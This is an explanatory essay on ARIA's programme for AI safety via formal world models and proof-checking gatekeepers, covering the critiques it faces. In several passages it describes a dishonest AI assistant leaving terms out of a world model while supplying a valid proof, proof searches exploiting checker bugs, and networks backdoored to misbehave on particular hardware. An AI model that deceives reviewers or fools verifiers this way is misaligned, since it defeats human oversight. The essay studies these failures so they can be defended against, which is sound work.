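CatColab comes from the Topos Institute, a mathematics institute in Berkeley whose British branch gets most of its money from ARIA. At a meeting in Bristol in August 2025, Topos showed the programme's researchers how to build models in CatColab. So the tool works, but building models is only the first step in Dalrymple's workflow. Ammann's thesis mentions CatColab once, in its reading list, as an environment for conceptual modelling.

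The next step is a database that stores models and proofs together. Innovate UK Business Connect lists 27-month contracts for this infrastructure and 30-month contracts for the interfaces, with a decision after the first year on whether to continue. In May 2026 Ammann was still describing what the database should do. It would store models as structured objects instead of text files, and each AI agent would work on its own copy and merge its changes later. Most importantly, the database could refuse a change submitted without a proof.

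Suppose, for example, that a team has certified the cooling loop for k between 0.8 and 1.2, with a controller whose actions stay between −0.2 and 0.2. New measurements then raise the upper limit of k to 1.4. An ordinary database would accept the new number and leave the old certificate unchanged. In Ammann's design, the database could reject the change and name the constraint it breaks. The equipment and the controller can now push the coolant by 5.8 degrees, but its contract allows only 5.

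HASH, a British startup, leads the work on interfaces. Its tools include Brunch, which helps people and AI agents write and audit models and specifications, and Petrinaut, a browser-based tool for drawing and simulating Petri nets. HASH wrote in May 2026 that it was excited about extending its platform to provide probabilistic proofs of safety, which it had not yet done. Ciaran Morinan, the company's technical chief, said in an interview with ARIA (2026) that it can take people a while to discover that they mean completely different things by "model" or "specification".

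### What the application teams were asked to do

ARIA (2024) offered £5.4m for the first phase of applications and planned £8.4m for the second. According to a notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, teams in the first phase would find out what customers need, collect datasets and design ways to evaluate controllers. Two to four groups would then get much more money to apply the tools that the rest of the programme had built.

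ARIA cancelled the second phase when it turned to cybersecurity, but it let the first-phase projects finish and considered extending a few of them. The cancellation largely explains why the application teams have produced so few certificates. Their contracts were mainly for preparation, and they would have used a gatekeeper in the second phase.

### Supply chains

The best-documented project is about medicine supply chains. HASH and the University of Oxford held more than a hundred interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 companies. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* reports that much of the reasoning behind decisions exists only in experts' heads, including when they think it's acceptable to bend a rule. Spreadsheets and scripts fill the gaps between the official systems. Each department optimises its own part, and people settle the conflicts in meetings.

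Those conditions make a world model hard to write. The modeller also has to include facts unrelated to physics. For example, two markets may be unable to share stock of chemically identical medicines because their regulators require different labels.

The team turned what it learned into a library of supply-chain processes and translated the processes into mathematical models, with help from Oxford and other ARIA-funded researchers. It also created synthetic data to test the models. The models are Petri nets of the kind that Master's team has adopted. *SDCPNs* (ARIA, 2026) gives the example of a batch of food whose token carries its product number and expiry date. An event can depend on these data, so that a batch ships only if it has more than a year of shelf life left. Each possible event has a random delay, and the one with the shortest delay happens first.

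Suppose a van takes 10 hours on average to deliver a batch and breaks down on average once in 1,000 hours. If both delays follow an exponential distribution, the usual choice, the van breaks down before it arrives with probability

$$\frac{1/1000}{1/1000 + 1/10} \approx 1\%$$

If the token records that the van is old, and old vans break down three times as often, the figure rises to about 3%. The batch's temperature changes in the meantime and determines whether the breakdown ruins it.

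Dei Vilkinsons, HASH's chief executive, works through a vaccine shipment in a post on ARIA's programme notebook. The shipment is late and its container is getting warmer. The controller can continue, pause the batch in cold storage, change the route, or send replacement stock. It tries to minimise waste, delay, cost and shortages. The specification separately forbids four things:

- delivering a batch that has failed its quality assessment or still needs one
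- choosing an action that makes it more likely that the batch gets too warm
- taking stock from a higher-priority destination to supply a lower-priority one
- breaking the approved rules for handling and transport

A certificate would have to show that the controller does any of these with probability at most ε. This specification is much more concrete than "harm nobody" and is a good sign that the approach suits the field. But Vilkinsons gives no value for ε and reports no certified controller or comparison with human planners.

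HASH uses Petrinaut in its commercial platform to model and optimise supply chains, the programme's clearest case of a deployed tool. It isn't yet a gatekeeper. Petrinaut's early method for checking these nets relies on random sampling, so its results are closer to those of a good test than to a proof. Vilkinsons notes that the nets are equivalent to general stochastic hybrid systems, the kind of model that seems to be missing from DOTS, so somebody apparently still has to connect the nets that industry is trying out to DOTS, the formalism that the theorists chose.

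### Energy, business processes and the rest

SAGEflex, an Oxford project, is about electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. Britain expects to connect millions of these devices to its grid over the next decade, and together they could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains that directing them all from one central computer would take too much computation and communication. Many learned controllers could coordinate with each other instead, but grid operators won't adopt them without safety guarantees.

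The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* gives the project's dates as February 2025 to May 2026 and sets out the problem and the aim. The aim is far beyond what verifiers can do. Exact proofs are already very slow with five state variables, so any guarantee for millions of devices would depend almost entirely on contracts between components.

The computer scientists Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker lead another project, on AI that manages business processes. They plan to write probabilistic models of these processes and analyse them with PRISM, an established program that calculates how likely a random process is to reach a given state. The plan also includes safety benchmarks for automated systems and trials with industry (University of Oxford, 2025). If the project works, it will support the argument for using a mature formalism rather than building a new common substrate, because PRISM needs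 no category theory.

ARIA's public pages describe only intentions for telecommunications and clinical trials. ARIA named both in its archived applications call as examples of what a gatekeeper might optimise. In late November 2026, the programme page still listed clinical trial design among the domains in which ARIA might demonstrate its tools, alongside grid balancing and supply chains.

### Why software comes first now

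ARIA cites HACMS, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017, as the precedent for its turn to cybersecurity. HACMS teams built formally verified control software for vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Expert red teams then tried to break in and failed, as Ammann recounts in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

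One of the verified components was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. One of its jobs is to stop other programs from interfering with each other. If it does this correctly, an attacker who takes over one program can't use it to take over the rest.

HACMS is good evidence that verified code can withstand skilled attackers on a real machine, but much weaker evidence that a gatekeeper would work. Its proofs were meant to keep intruders out of the helicopter's software, and they didn't certify a learned pilot against a model of the weather.

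Verification was also very labour-intensive. seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that rate a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and probably more, because proof effort has tended to scale badly with size. ARIA is betting that AI can remove most of this labour. Researchers at the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, have already used general-purpose AI to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean. They also proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back exactly the original data.

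Software is easier to verify than a physical plant because people wrote it, and its text largely determines what it does. In the cooling loop, an engineer has to measure the coefficient k, which may drift. According to ARIA's cybersecurity call, an attacker who can only send bits through wires has a bounded set of options. If a proof covers all of them, the attacker has no exploit left to find.

The argument is sound, but it covers only part of the problem. The call excludes attackers who trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers or measure a chip's physical emissions. By its estimate, purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Checking a program's source code may also not be enough, since a compiler can turn correct code into a vulnerable program. Somebody also has to build a model of the hardware, because the behaviour of a processor's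 instructions is usually defined only in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose.

The eight cybersecurity projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In each sprint, a team spends six weeks building a component and proving its key security properties. The red team, which can watch all of this work, then spends a week attacking the component. In the last week, the team studies the results and picks a new target. The call scheduled the first sprint for September 2026, but ARIA's page in late November reported no proofs or attacks yet.

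This is a sensible way to learn quickly, and verified components would be valuable whatever happens to the original plan. But a verified firewall doesn't need a learned controller, a model of physical randomness or any Knightian uncertainty, so even complete success would leave the hardest parts of Dalrymple's proposal untested. Ammann's thesis leaves open whether to run another applications call in 2027.

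## Whether the world model matches the world

Two plants could have the same cooling loop but different values of the heat feedback k, the number of degrees the coolant warms for each degree the equipment is above target. Suppose k is 1 at the first plant and 1.3 at the second. If an engineer uses the same certificate, which assumes k = 1, at both plants, the checker gives the same answer for both, although the certificate's conclusion is false at the second. A better checker wouldn't help, because nothing in the file distinguishes the plants. The engineer could add sensor readings to the file, but then the proof would assume that the sensors are right.

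A valid proof establishes that the controller is safe *if* the plant behaves as the model describes. Evidence that it does has to come from measurements, experiments and people who know the plant.

### Ways to be wrong

The simplest mistake is a wrong number. With k = 1, the contracts certify the loop for any controller that keeps its actions between −1 and 1, including one that does nothing. Now let k really be 1.3, and start at the edge of the safe region, with the coolant 10 degrees too warm and the equipment 4. If the controller does nothing, then

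$$x' = 0.5\cdot 10 + 1.3\cdot 4 = 10.2 \qquad\qquad y' = 0.2\cdot 10 + 0.5\cdot 4 = 4$$

The coolant exceeds its limit in one step, although the old certificate still passes the checker. The deviations then grow by about 1% a step, and after about 70 steps the coolant is 20 degrees too warm.

The machine with the fault count is even more sensitive. Its certificate assumes that the count rises with probability at most 0.2 at each step, which keeps the risk of going from 3 faults to 10 at about 0.00006. If the true probability is 0.25, the exact formula for this process gives

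$$\frac{3^3-1}{3^{10}-1} = \frac{26}{59{,}048} \approx 0.00044$$

That is over four times the permitted 1 in 10,000, and about seven times what the model predicts.

More data can fix an error like this. A certificate from 3 faults exists for any probability up to 0.21. An engineer who sees the count rise in 20% of about 4,500 steps can rule out a probability above 0.21 at the usual 95% confidence. That confidence level is too loose for a limit of 1 in 10,000, because it lets a bad machine through up to one time in 20. Reducing that error rate to one in 10,000 takes only about 23,000 steps.

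The data help much less if the model has the wrong structure. For example, faults might cause more faults, so that the probability of a rise is 0.2 with up to five faults and 0.5 with six or more. A machine that starts with three faults reaches six in only about 1.5% of episodes, so rises would still occur in about 20.5% of all recorded steps. But the risk of reaching 10 faults would be about 0.0038, or 38 times the permitted bound. An engineer who estimates a single rate for all fault counts could collect records for years without noticing the error.

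A model can also leave something out. Suppose k really is 1, but the sun on an outside wall adds 1.5 degrees to the coolant at every step. With an idle controller, the loop multiplies a constant disturbance by ten, so the coolant settles 15 degrees above target. Software has the same problem, even though code is exact. In the LessWrong comments on an essay about formal verification, one reader asks how anyone could prove that a program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. The model would need to contain that server's code and the code of everything else the program might reach.

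People are even harder to model because they react to the system, as drivers may once they get used to self-driving cars. In the data centre, the managers might notice that the equipment always stays cool and install more servers, which could raise k from 1 to 1.3. The certificate, though correct on the first day, would then be wrong because the controller worked so well. Records from before deployment can't reveal this, but a cautious trial might.

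### Can anyone build a good enough model?

Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody will have adequate models of the most serious AI threats in time. As an example of what verification can do, Dickson cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs wouldn't make the lander's software fail. The proof didn't cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the onboard computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

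The essay's main biological example is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. A Google team's map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Social models look no easier to build. A proof that a chatbot's answer will mislead nobody would have to cover everyone who might read it and every setting in which they might repeat it, since even a true statement can mislead out of context.

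In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds more bluntly compares the biology required for such a screen to a thousand years of progress in the field.

One commenter on the Alignment Forum called Dickson's essay a straw man, saying the actual proposal was for DNA synthesisers that can't make *certain* pathogens. The commenter is partly right, because the position paper contains both this proposal and the one Dickson criticises.

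The narrow version only involves comparing orders with a list of known dangers. But in one of their worked examples, Dalrymple and colleagues require the system to reject any sequence that could help to make a pathogen, a toxic chemical or another harmful substance, and the world model is the relationship between molecular structure and disease. Dickson's objection applies to this broader version. Dickson's argument is weaker where it treats the proposal as a promise of zero failures, because the proposal's definition allows any stated bound on the risk.

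Steve Omohundro, one of the position paper's co-authors, replied in the LessWrong comments that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in them. Another commenter objected that the links between these levels are mostly empirical, so someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze couldn't work out how it freezes under pressure. This objection matters for a gatekeeper even if Omohundro is right about the physics, because nobody can derive k from the laws of particles without also knowing the state of the pump, the pipes and the coolant. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply.

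Dickson also predicted that AI would help with proofs well before it helped much with models. The prediction has been right so far. AI systems were proving research-level theorems by late 2026, while ARIA's programme had not yet reported a certified model of a physical plant.

### What conservatism costs

Ammann's *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. The claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is true whether the temperature is 20 or 49. The modeller should widen the range for each uncertain quantity until it safely contains the true value.

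Ammann applies this to viruses. The screen would check whether any protein that the virus codes for could pair with any protein on the surface of human cells to let the virus in, instead of simulating a body. Each check involves a patch of cell membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair works, the virus can't infect anyone. Ammann admits that the full scheme is too hard for current capabilities and that the screen would also block some helpful gene therapies.

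Conservatism is the right remedy for wrong numbers, but it has a drawback. The table shows how this drawback grows for the machine with the fault count, where the limit on risk is still 1 in 10,000.

| Highest probability of a rise that the model allows | Largest starting count that can get a certificate |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 4 |
| 0.20 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.30 | None |

An engineer who allows for a probability of 0.25 can still get a certificate, but only for a machine with one fault. Mechanics would have to repair two of the three current faults before the controller could take over. If the true probability is 0.2, those repairs would be unnecessary. An engineer who allows for 0.30 can't use the controller at all.

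In the cooling loop, the drawbacks of a conservative model depend on the controller. A contract that limits only the size of the actions has no margin left once k might be 1.3. The controller that returns −0.5x keeps the loop within its limits for any k up to 2.5, but it needs a cooler that can shift the temperature by 5 degrees a step instead of 1. Neither Ammann nor Dalrymple and colleagues estimate such drawbacks for a real system, so it is hard to tell how often a conservative model would still leave a controller worth using.

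Wider ranges don't help with something the modeller never listed. The virus screen assumes that entering a human cell is the only route to harm, but Dickson's essay mentions another, inserting a sequence directly into human DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A virus that destroys wheat would also pass the screen.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. This objection is too strong for a cooling loop, where a few lines of arithmetic produce one, but it is much harder to dismiss for human behaviour. Another commenter asked Ammann to sketch a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

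### Narrower jobs and larger sets of models

Ammann doesn't propose to model psychology in that way. In the reply, Ammann recommends the approach for fields with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains, and advises against it for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Crowds are easier to model because individual differences average out, but only while people act more or less independently. A controller that sends the same price signal to millions of homes could make their appliances all switch on at once.

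Omohundro makes the related point that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems if they build systems that are easy to verify. This also partly answers a more theoretical criticism. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits, and reports a proof that even simple forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Designers may be able to avoid the hard cases if they can choose what to build, but they can't if they have to model an existing city.

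Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but near-future AI in general to argue that it is important. This was a fair complaint about the 2024 plan, when the programme hoped to persuade the world to use frontier AI only behind a gatekeeper. It has less force now that the programme has given up that hope. In a May 2026 thesis, Ammann also lowers the aim for models of climate, epidemics and the economy, suggesting that verification may have to target consistency instead of correctness. Checking consistency would help find contradictions, but two economic models can be consistent with each other and both fail to predict a recession.

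When the model does have to include people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Choosing the set is difficult. If it includes a driver who swerves into the car at the last moment, no controller can pass. If the designers leave that driver out, they are making a claim about how people drive and need evidence for it.

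They also offer a simple way to account for doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller that is proved safe for n steps is really safe with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

A grid controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day, so with an ε of one in a million, the guarantee for a day is only about 92%. Keeping the risk from model error to 1 in 10,000 a day would take an ε of about 1 in 860 million, which nobody could measure before deployment. Errors also usually last longer than one step. If k is wrong, it is probably wrong all day, so the probability that the model is wrong at all is a more useful number. If that probability is even 1%, it is a hundred times the daily risk of 1 in 10,000 that the specification permits.

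Dalrymple and colleagues have two broader replies. The first is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. That is a real advantage, but testing has one too, because a road test includes wheel slip even if nobody thought of it. The delivery robot's designers learned from such a test that their proof needed a larger margin.

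The other reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must itself be able to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. This doesn't show that a model good enough for a gatekeeper is possible. A gatekeeper's model has to cover every dangerous plan that might work, even though an attacker needs to find only one. People also need to be able to audit the model, which they can't do if its predictions are buried in a neural network's weights.

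### The comparison with aircraft and reactors

Society already relies on risk calculations for aircraft and nuclear plants, and Dalrymple and colleagues want at least the same standard for equally dangerous AI systems. In those industries, the developer has to state the assumptions behind a safety case, and the regulator can reject them. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges as an example of what theory can achieve. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better understanding of engineering later cut the rate to under 0.4% a decade.

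The history is encouraging, but engineers learned partly from failures, such as bridges that collapsed. Aircraft and reactor designs change slowly enough for operating experience to build up, whereas an operator might retrain a neural controller every month. The older industries' models have also relied on wrong assumptions. In 2011 a tsunami much higher than the designers had allowed for flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond to a control fault faster and more reliably than they did. The comparison is a good argument for requiring AI developers to produce a safety case, but a weaker one for trusting the risk estimate in a new safety case.

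### When AI systems write the model

In Dalrymple's workflow, AI assistants draft much of the world model and people review it. Ammann warns in a reply against automating the job completely, because mistakes or deliberate scheming by the AI could then end up in the model. The reviewers therefore have to be able to find both mistakes and deliberate scheming in the drafts.

Omissions may be the hardest errors to find. If an assistant leaves the heat feedback out of the cooling loop, the models of the coolant and the equipment are still correct, and all the types match. But the contract now permits actions of up to 5 degrees. With the real k at 1, such an action can take the coolant from 10 degrees above target to 14. A reviewer would have to notice that a term is missing from a file in which every line looks reasonable.

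People are not very good at a much easier version of this task. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people short formal specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag, and asked whether each one guaranteed a win, allowed a loss, or was impossible to satisfy. Participants were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. They tended to approve the specifications, and were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed the team to lose. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but were just as confident when they were wrong.

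Most of the participants were new to the task and worked alone without tools, so a team of specialists with several weeks should do better. But the specifications had at most 49 symbols, and a model of a power grid would be much longer. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) documents misconceptions about a standard specification language even among people trained in it, and warns that a tool will apply a misunderstood property with no safeguard against the mistake.

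AI systems write formal specifications fairly well when the task is small and clear. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), the AI-written conditions were logically equivalent to an expert's for 106 of 110 programs. Human authors are an imperfect standard, though. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), validated human specifications covered 30.5% of a benchmark, compared with 36.0% for validated specifications from a pool of AI models.

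*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of which errors survive checking. An AI pipeline wrote specifications for programming problems, each in two forms, and kept those that passed both a set of tests and a review by AI judges. Experts then reviewed 300 of the problems and found errors in 21, and an attempt to prove the programs correct exposed one more. In nine cases both forms contained the same misunderstanding, so a proof that the two forms agreed could not have revealed it.

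An error rate of 7% is low for a first draft, but a world model with 50 parts, each with an independent 7% chance of an error, would have only about a 3% chance of being entirely right. The parts would also be harder to specify than programming exercises, which come with a clear description and known answers.

Source material can also mislead an AI that is writing a world model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave language models a written requirement and a program that might be faulty. When the program was wrong, the models sometimes wrote a specification that was too weak to expose the bug or that described the bug as correct behaviour. More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve this. An assistant that learns about a plant from its old control software could similarly copy the software's mistakes into the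 world model.

AI reviewers can help direct people's attention to possible errors. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), models checked 405 generated specifications for errors and agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 64% of the time. The models reported errors in 64% of the specifications, while the human reviewers reported them in 44%. False alarms like these are tolerable in a first screening, but they make the models unsuitable for the final decision. None of these studies tested reviewers against an author who was trying to hide something.

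The most promising approach is probably for reviewers to read less and test more. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example runs alongside a specification, which fits the counterexample tools Ammann wants. In the study of 110 programs, tests exposed the wrong specifications. For a plant, the equivalent is to compare the model's predictions with measurements. Warming the equipment by a degree and watching the coolant would reveal a missing heat feedback within minutes. But a missing cause of rare accidents might not show up in any record the reviewers have.

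Ammann's thesis acknowledges that how much the programme can gain from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". It leaves open whether to assume frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. This qualifies the original promise that nobody would have to trust the AI, because a dishonest assistant could leave the heat feedback out of the model and then supply a valid proof.

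## What else a valid proof leaves unchecked

Suppose the engineers have measured k correctly, the model includes everything that matters, and everyone accepts the specification. A certificate still depends on the program that checked it, the code that runs the controller, the processor, the sensors, and whoever installed them. The trusted base is everything that has to be correct for a checked proof's guarantee to hold, and good design can shrink it but not eliminate it.

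### The checker and its axioms

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts.

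The disproof was wrong because the kernel had skipped a check on certain nested definitions. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "false", from which every statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after that report, according to the account quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but Lean (2026) notes that a proof can exploit unrelated bugs in two checkers at once, as Kumar's proof did.

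In September, Lean's developers blocked three more ways to prove "false", all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. In the first, the result of a kernel check could depend on which checks the kernel had run earlier. The second also worked on nanoda. The third, which required a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, overflowed a counter in the software underneath the kernel.

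According to Lean's release notes, these bugs matter only for deliberately constructed proofs from an untrusted source. Most mathematicians can therefore ignore them, but a gatekeeper can't, because all its proofs come from untrusted AI. A search rewarded whenever the checker accepts something might find a bug in the checker instead of a proof. AI now finds such bugs and developers fix them quickly, which is reassuring. Still, counting another fixed on 22 July, there have been five in under eight weeks in one of the world's most carefully watched proof checkers.

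The usual remedy is to use several independent checkers. Lean's June slides list at least four kernels, and any disagreement between them exposes a bug. But separately written checkers can contain the same mistake, and an attacker can combine different mistakes.

A gatekeeper could also rely less on the kernel. The certificate for the machine with the fault count includes a general theorem that such a function bounds the probability of harm. Mathematicians could check that theorem once, over months, with every available kernel. Each new controller then adds a handful of inequalities, which a far simpler program can check. That program would still need correct arithmetic, which isn't guaranteed. Lean now requires a recent version of GMP, a widely used library for large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean accept false results.

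The trusted base also includes axioms, which are statements that a proof may use without proving them. A single false axiom can make every statement provable. A checker can list the axioms a certificate depends on, but somebody has to read the list and decide whether to believe them.

### From the network to the running code

In September 2026 Lean accepted a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The "proof" exploited a low-level function for cutting up text, whose mathematical description didn't match what it did when run. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) stresses that the kernel's logic was not at fault. Neural network verification has the same kind of mismatch, because most verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, while computers round them.

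Rounding can make a certified controller useless. With k = 2, the controller that returns −0.5x keeps the cooling loop within its limits, and one that does nothing doesn't. Here is a network with one neuron that computes −0.5x in a roundabout way:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(10^9 - 0.5x) - 10^9$$

In exact arithmetic the two billions cancel. But many networks run in single precision, a format with about seven significant digits, in which representable numbers near a billion are 64 apart. If the coolant is 10 degrees too warm, the computer subtracts 5 from a billion, rounds the answer back to a billion, and returns an action of 0. It returns 0 for every x between −10 and 10. With the equipment 4 degrees too warm, the coolant then goes to 13 degrees, even though the proof is valid for the network in exact arithmetic.

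In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) reported an early case of rounding errors undermining real verification results. They tested image classifiers using a verifier that was supposed to give exact answers, dimming each picture until the verifier only just certified that no small change could alter its label. Then they made tiny random changes within the certified range until rounding errors caused the network to give a different answer. They had to search separately for each way of running the network, because each rounded differently.

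Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that had been formally verified and did its own arithmetic exactly. On three ordinary networks, rounding broke certificates only for input changes of about 0.000002 or less, while the usual test allows changes of 0.14 to 0.3. At those usual sizes, Murray's search found no false certificates for real test images. Murray then tampered with the networks' weights by adding large numbers that cancel, much as in the cooling example. The three networks stayed nearly as accurate, but at least 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of their certificates were now false.

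Rounding is a small problem for networks built in good faith, but a gatekeeper has to be designed for networks from untrusted sources, where rounding is a serious problem.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) went further and built networks that behave well or badly depending on the computer. Because computers round as they add, a sum can change with the order of addition, which depends on the software, the processor, and how many inputs the computer handles together. The table shows how accurately one of their networks classified handwritten digits, with the same weights throughout.

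| Software and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

All eight verifiers tested caught this backdoor. None caught a version that reacts to the number of digits the computer keeps, or a harder version based on the order of addition, although the harder one did not activate in any of the eight settings in the table.

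One remedy is to include the rounding in the proof. Szász and colleagues show that simple bound propagation is reliable if it uses the same order of operations and rounding as the deployed network. For the one-neuron controller above, it would show only that the action lies between −64 and 64, so the proof would correctly fail. Murray instead proves a limit on how far rounding can move a network's outputs. That method rejected every certificate known to be false, taking milliseconds per image. The theory's proof is machine-checked, assuming some listed axioms about matrices, but the program that applies it is unverified Python.

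Another remedy is to verify the code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11%, a wrong verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

Errors also arise when developers export a network from the program that trained it to the one that verifies it. The two programs may pad the edge of an image differently or put a table's axes in a different order, so the certificate applies to a slightly different network. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) address this in *TorchLean* by defining a network once, in Lean, and using that definition both to run the network and to check claims about it. They acknowledge that the fast code for graphics processors (GPUs) is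 unverified.

CompCert, a verified compiler for C, comes with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as its source code does. It doesn't produce code for GPUs, which run most large networks. But the controllers that anyone can certify today are tiny, so an ordinary processor could run them one operation at a time, always in the same order. That would remove most of the problems in this section, at least until verifiers can handle bigger networks.

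The proofs' assumptions also remain unchecked. A post on kirancodes.me describes two bugs found by automated testing of the compression library that AI had rewritten and verified in Lean. One was in the library's archive-handling code, where nobody had specified what should happen with a false file size. The other was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on.

### Hardware, sensors and the right weights

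A proof about code assumes that the processor works as its manual describes. Suppose a stray particle flips the bit that holds the sign of the controller's −0.5. The controller then heats coolant that is already too warm, and with k = 1 it can take the coolant from 10 degrees above target to 14. Error-correcting memory prevents most such accidents, as does running several processors and taking the majority result. But a majority doesn't help if the processors share a design fault. Intel's Pentium processors got some divisions slightly wrong, a fault that came to light in 1994, and three Pentiums would have given the same wrong answer. A limiter on separate hardware is a better defence here. If it holds every action between −1 and 1, the coolant stays 10 degrees above target even with the sign reversed.

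A faulty sensor can just as easily make a proof's guarantee fail. If the coolant sensor comes loose and always reads "on target", the controller −0.5x does nothing, and with k = 2 the loop leaves its limits. The modeller can allow for a sensor that is a degree or two out, but hardly for one that could read anything. Engineers can add sensors of different kinds and compare their readings. They can also have each sensor sign its readings cryptographically, which stops anyone from forging them in transit. A signature shows which device sent a reading, but not whether the device is still touching the pipe.

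A valid proof also doesn't guarantee that the operators are running the controller that passed. A certificate can include a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight does. With remote attestation, a security chip records the software the computer loads and signs the record, so an inspector elsewhere can compare it with the certificate.

The table of digit readers shows that a fingerprint of the weights isn't enough, so the signed record also has to cover the libraries, the precision and the settings. Even then, the inspector has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a record made when the software loads may miss later changes. Attestation also doesn't show that the computer with the right software is the one connected to the cooler, so somebody has to check that in person.

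### Effects outside the interface

In the world model, a controller affects the world only through its outputs. A real controller also runs on a computer that could be attacked, and people may read what it produces. A proof covers these effects only if the modeller included them.

If a world model describes an advice-giving system's output only as text on a screen, a valid proof could show that the system does nothing except display text, even though a reader can be persuaded to act on it. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) compares the reader to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The chatbot passes on a harmful plan as data, and a person carries it out. The paper concludes that nobody can verify in general that a chatbot's output is safe to read. Its argument is an analogy rather than a proof, since people can refuse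 and no one has a formal model of when they will. The analogy still explains why a list of approved tools offers little protection if one of the tools is a person, who can take actions that aren't on the list.

The reader can also be another AI system. Franco and Gershenson describe one agent that only sends a number and another that does something dangerous only when it receives that number. Each agent is safe until the two are combined. The rule for combining contracts still holds here. The second agent counted as safe only because nobody modelled its incoming messages. Its contract would have had to assume that the dangerous number never arrives, and the first agent would then have failed the wiring check.

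The gatekeeper is exposed to attack on its host computer because it has to open files written by an untrusted AI. The Lean bug of 22 July needed a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and Lean's developers say such a program already had more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted. So a gatekeeper should treat certificates as data, never run code that comes with them, and do the final check on a separate machine. An isolating kernel such as seL4 helps contain whatever goes wrong, but its proofs also cover only the channels in their model.

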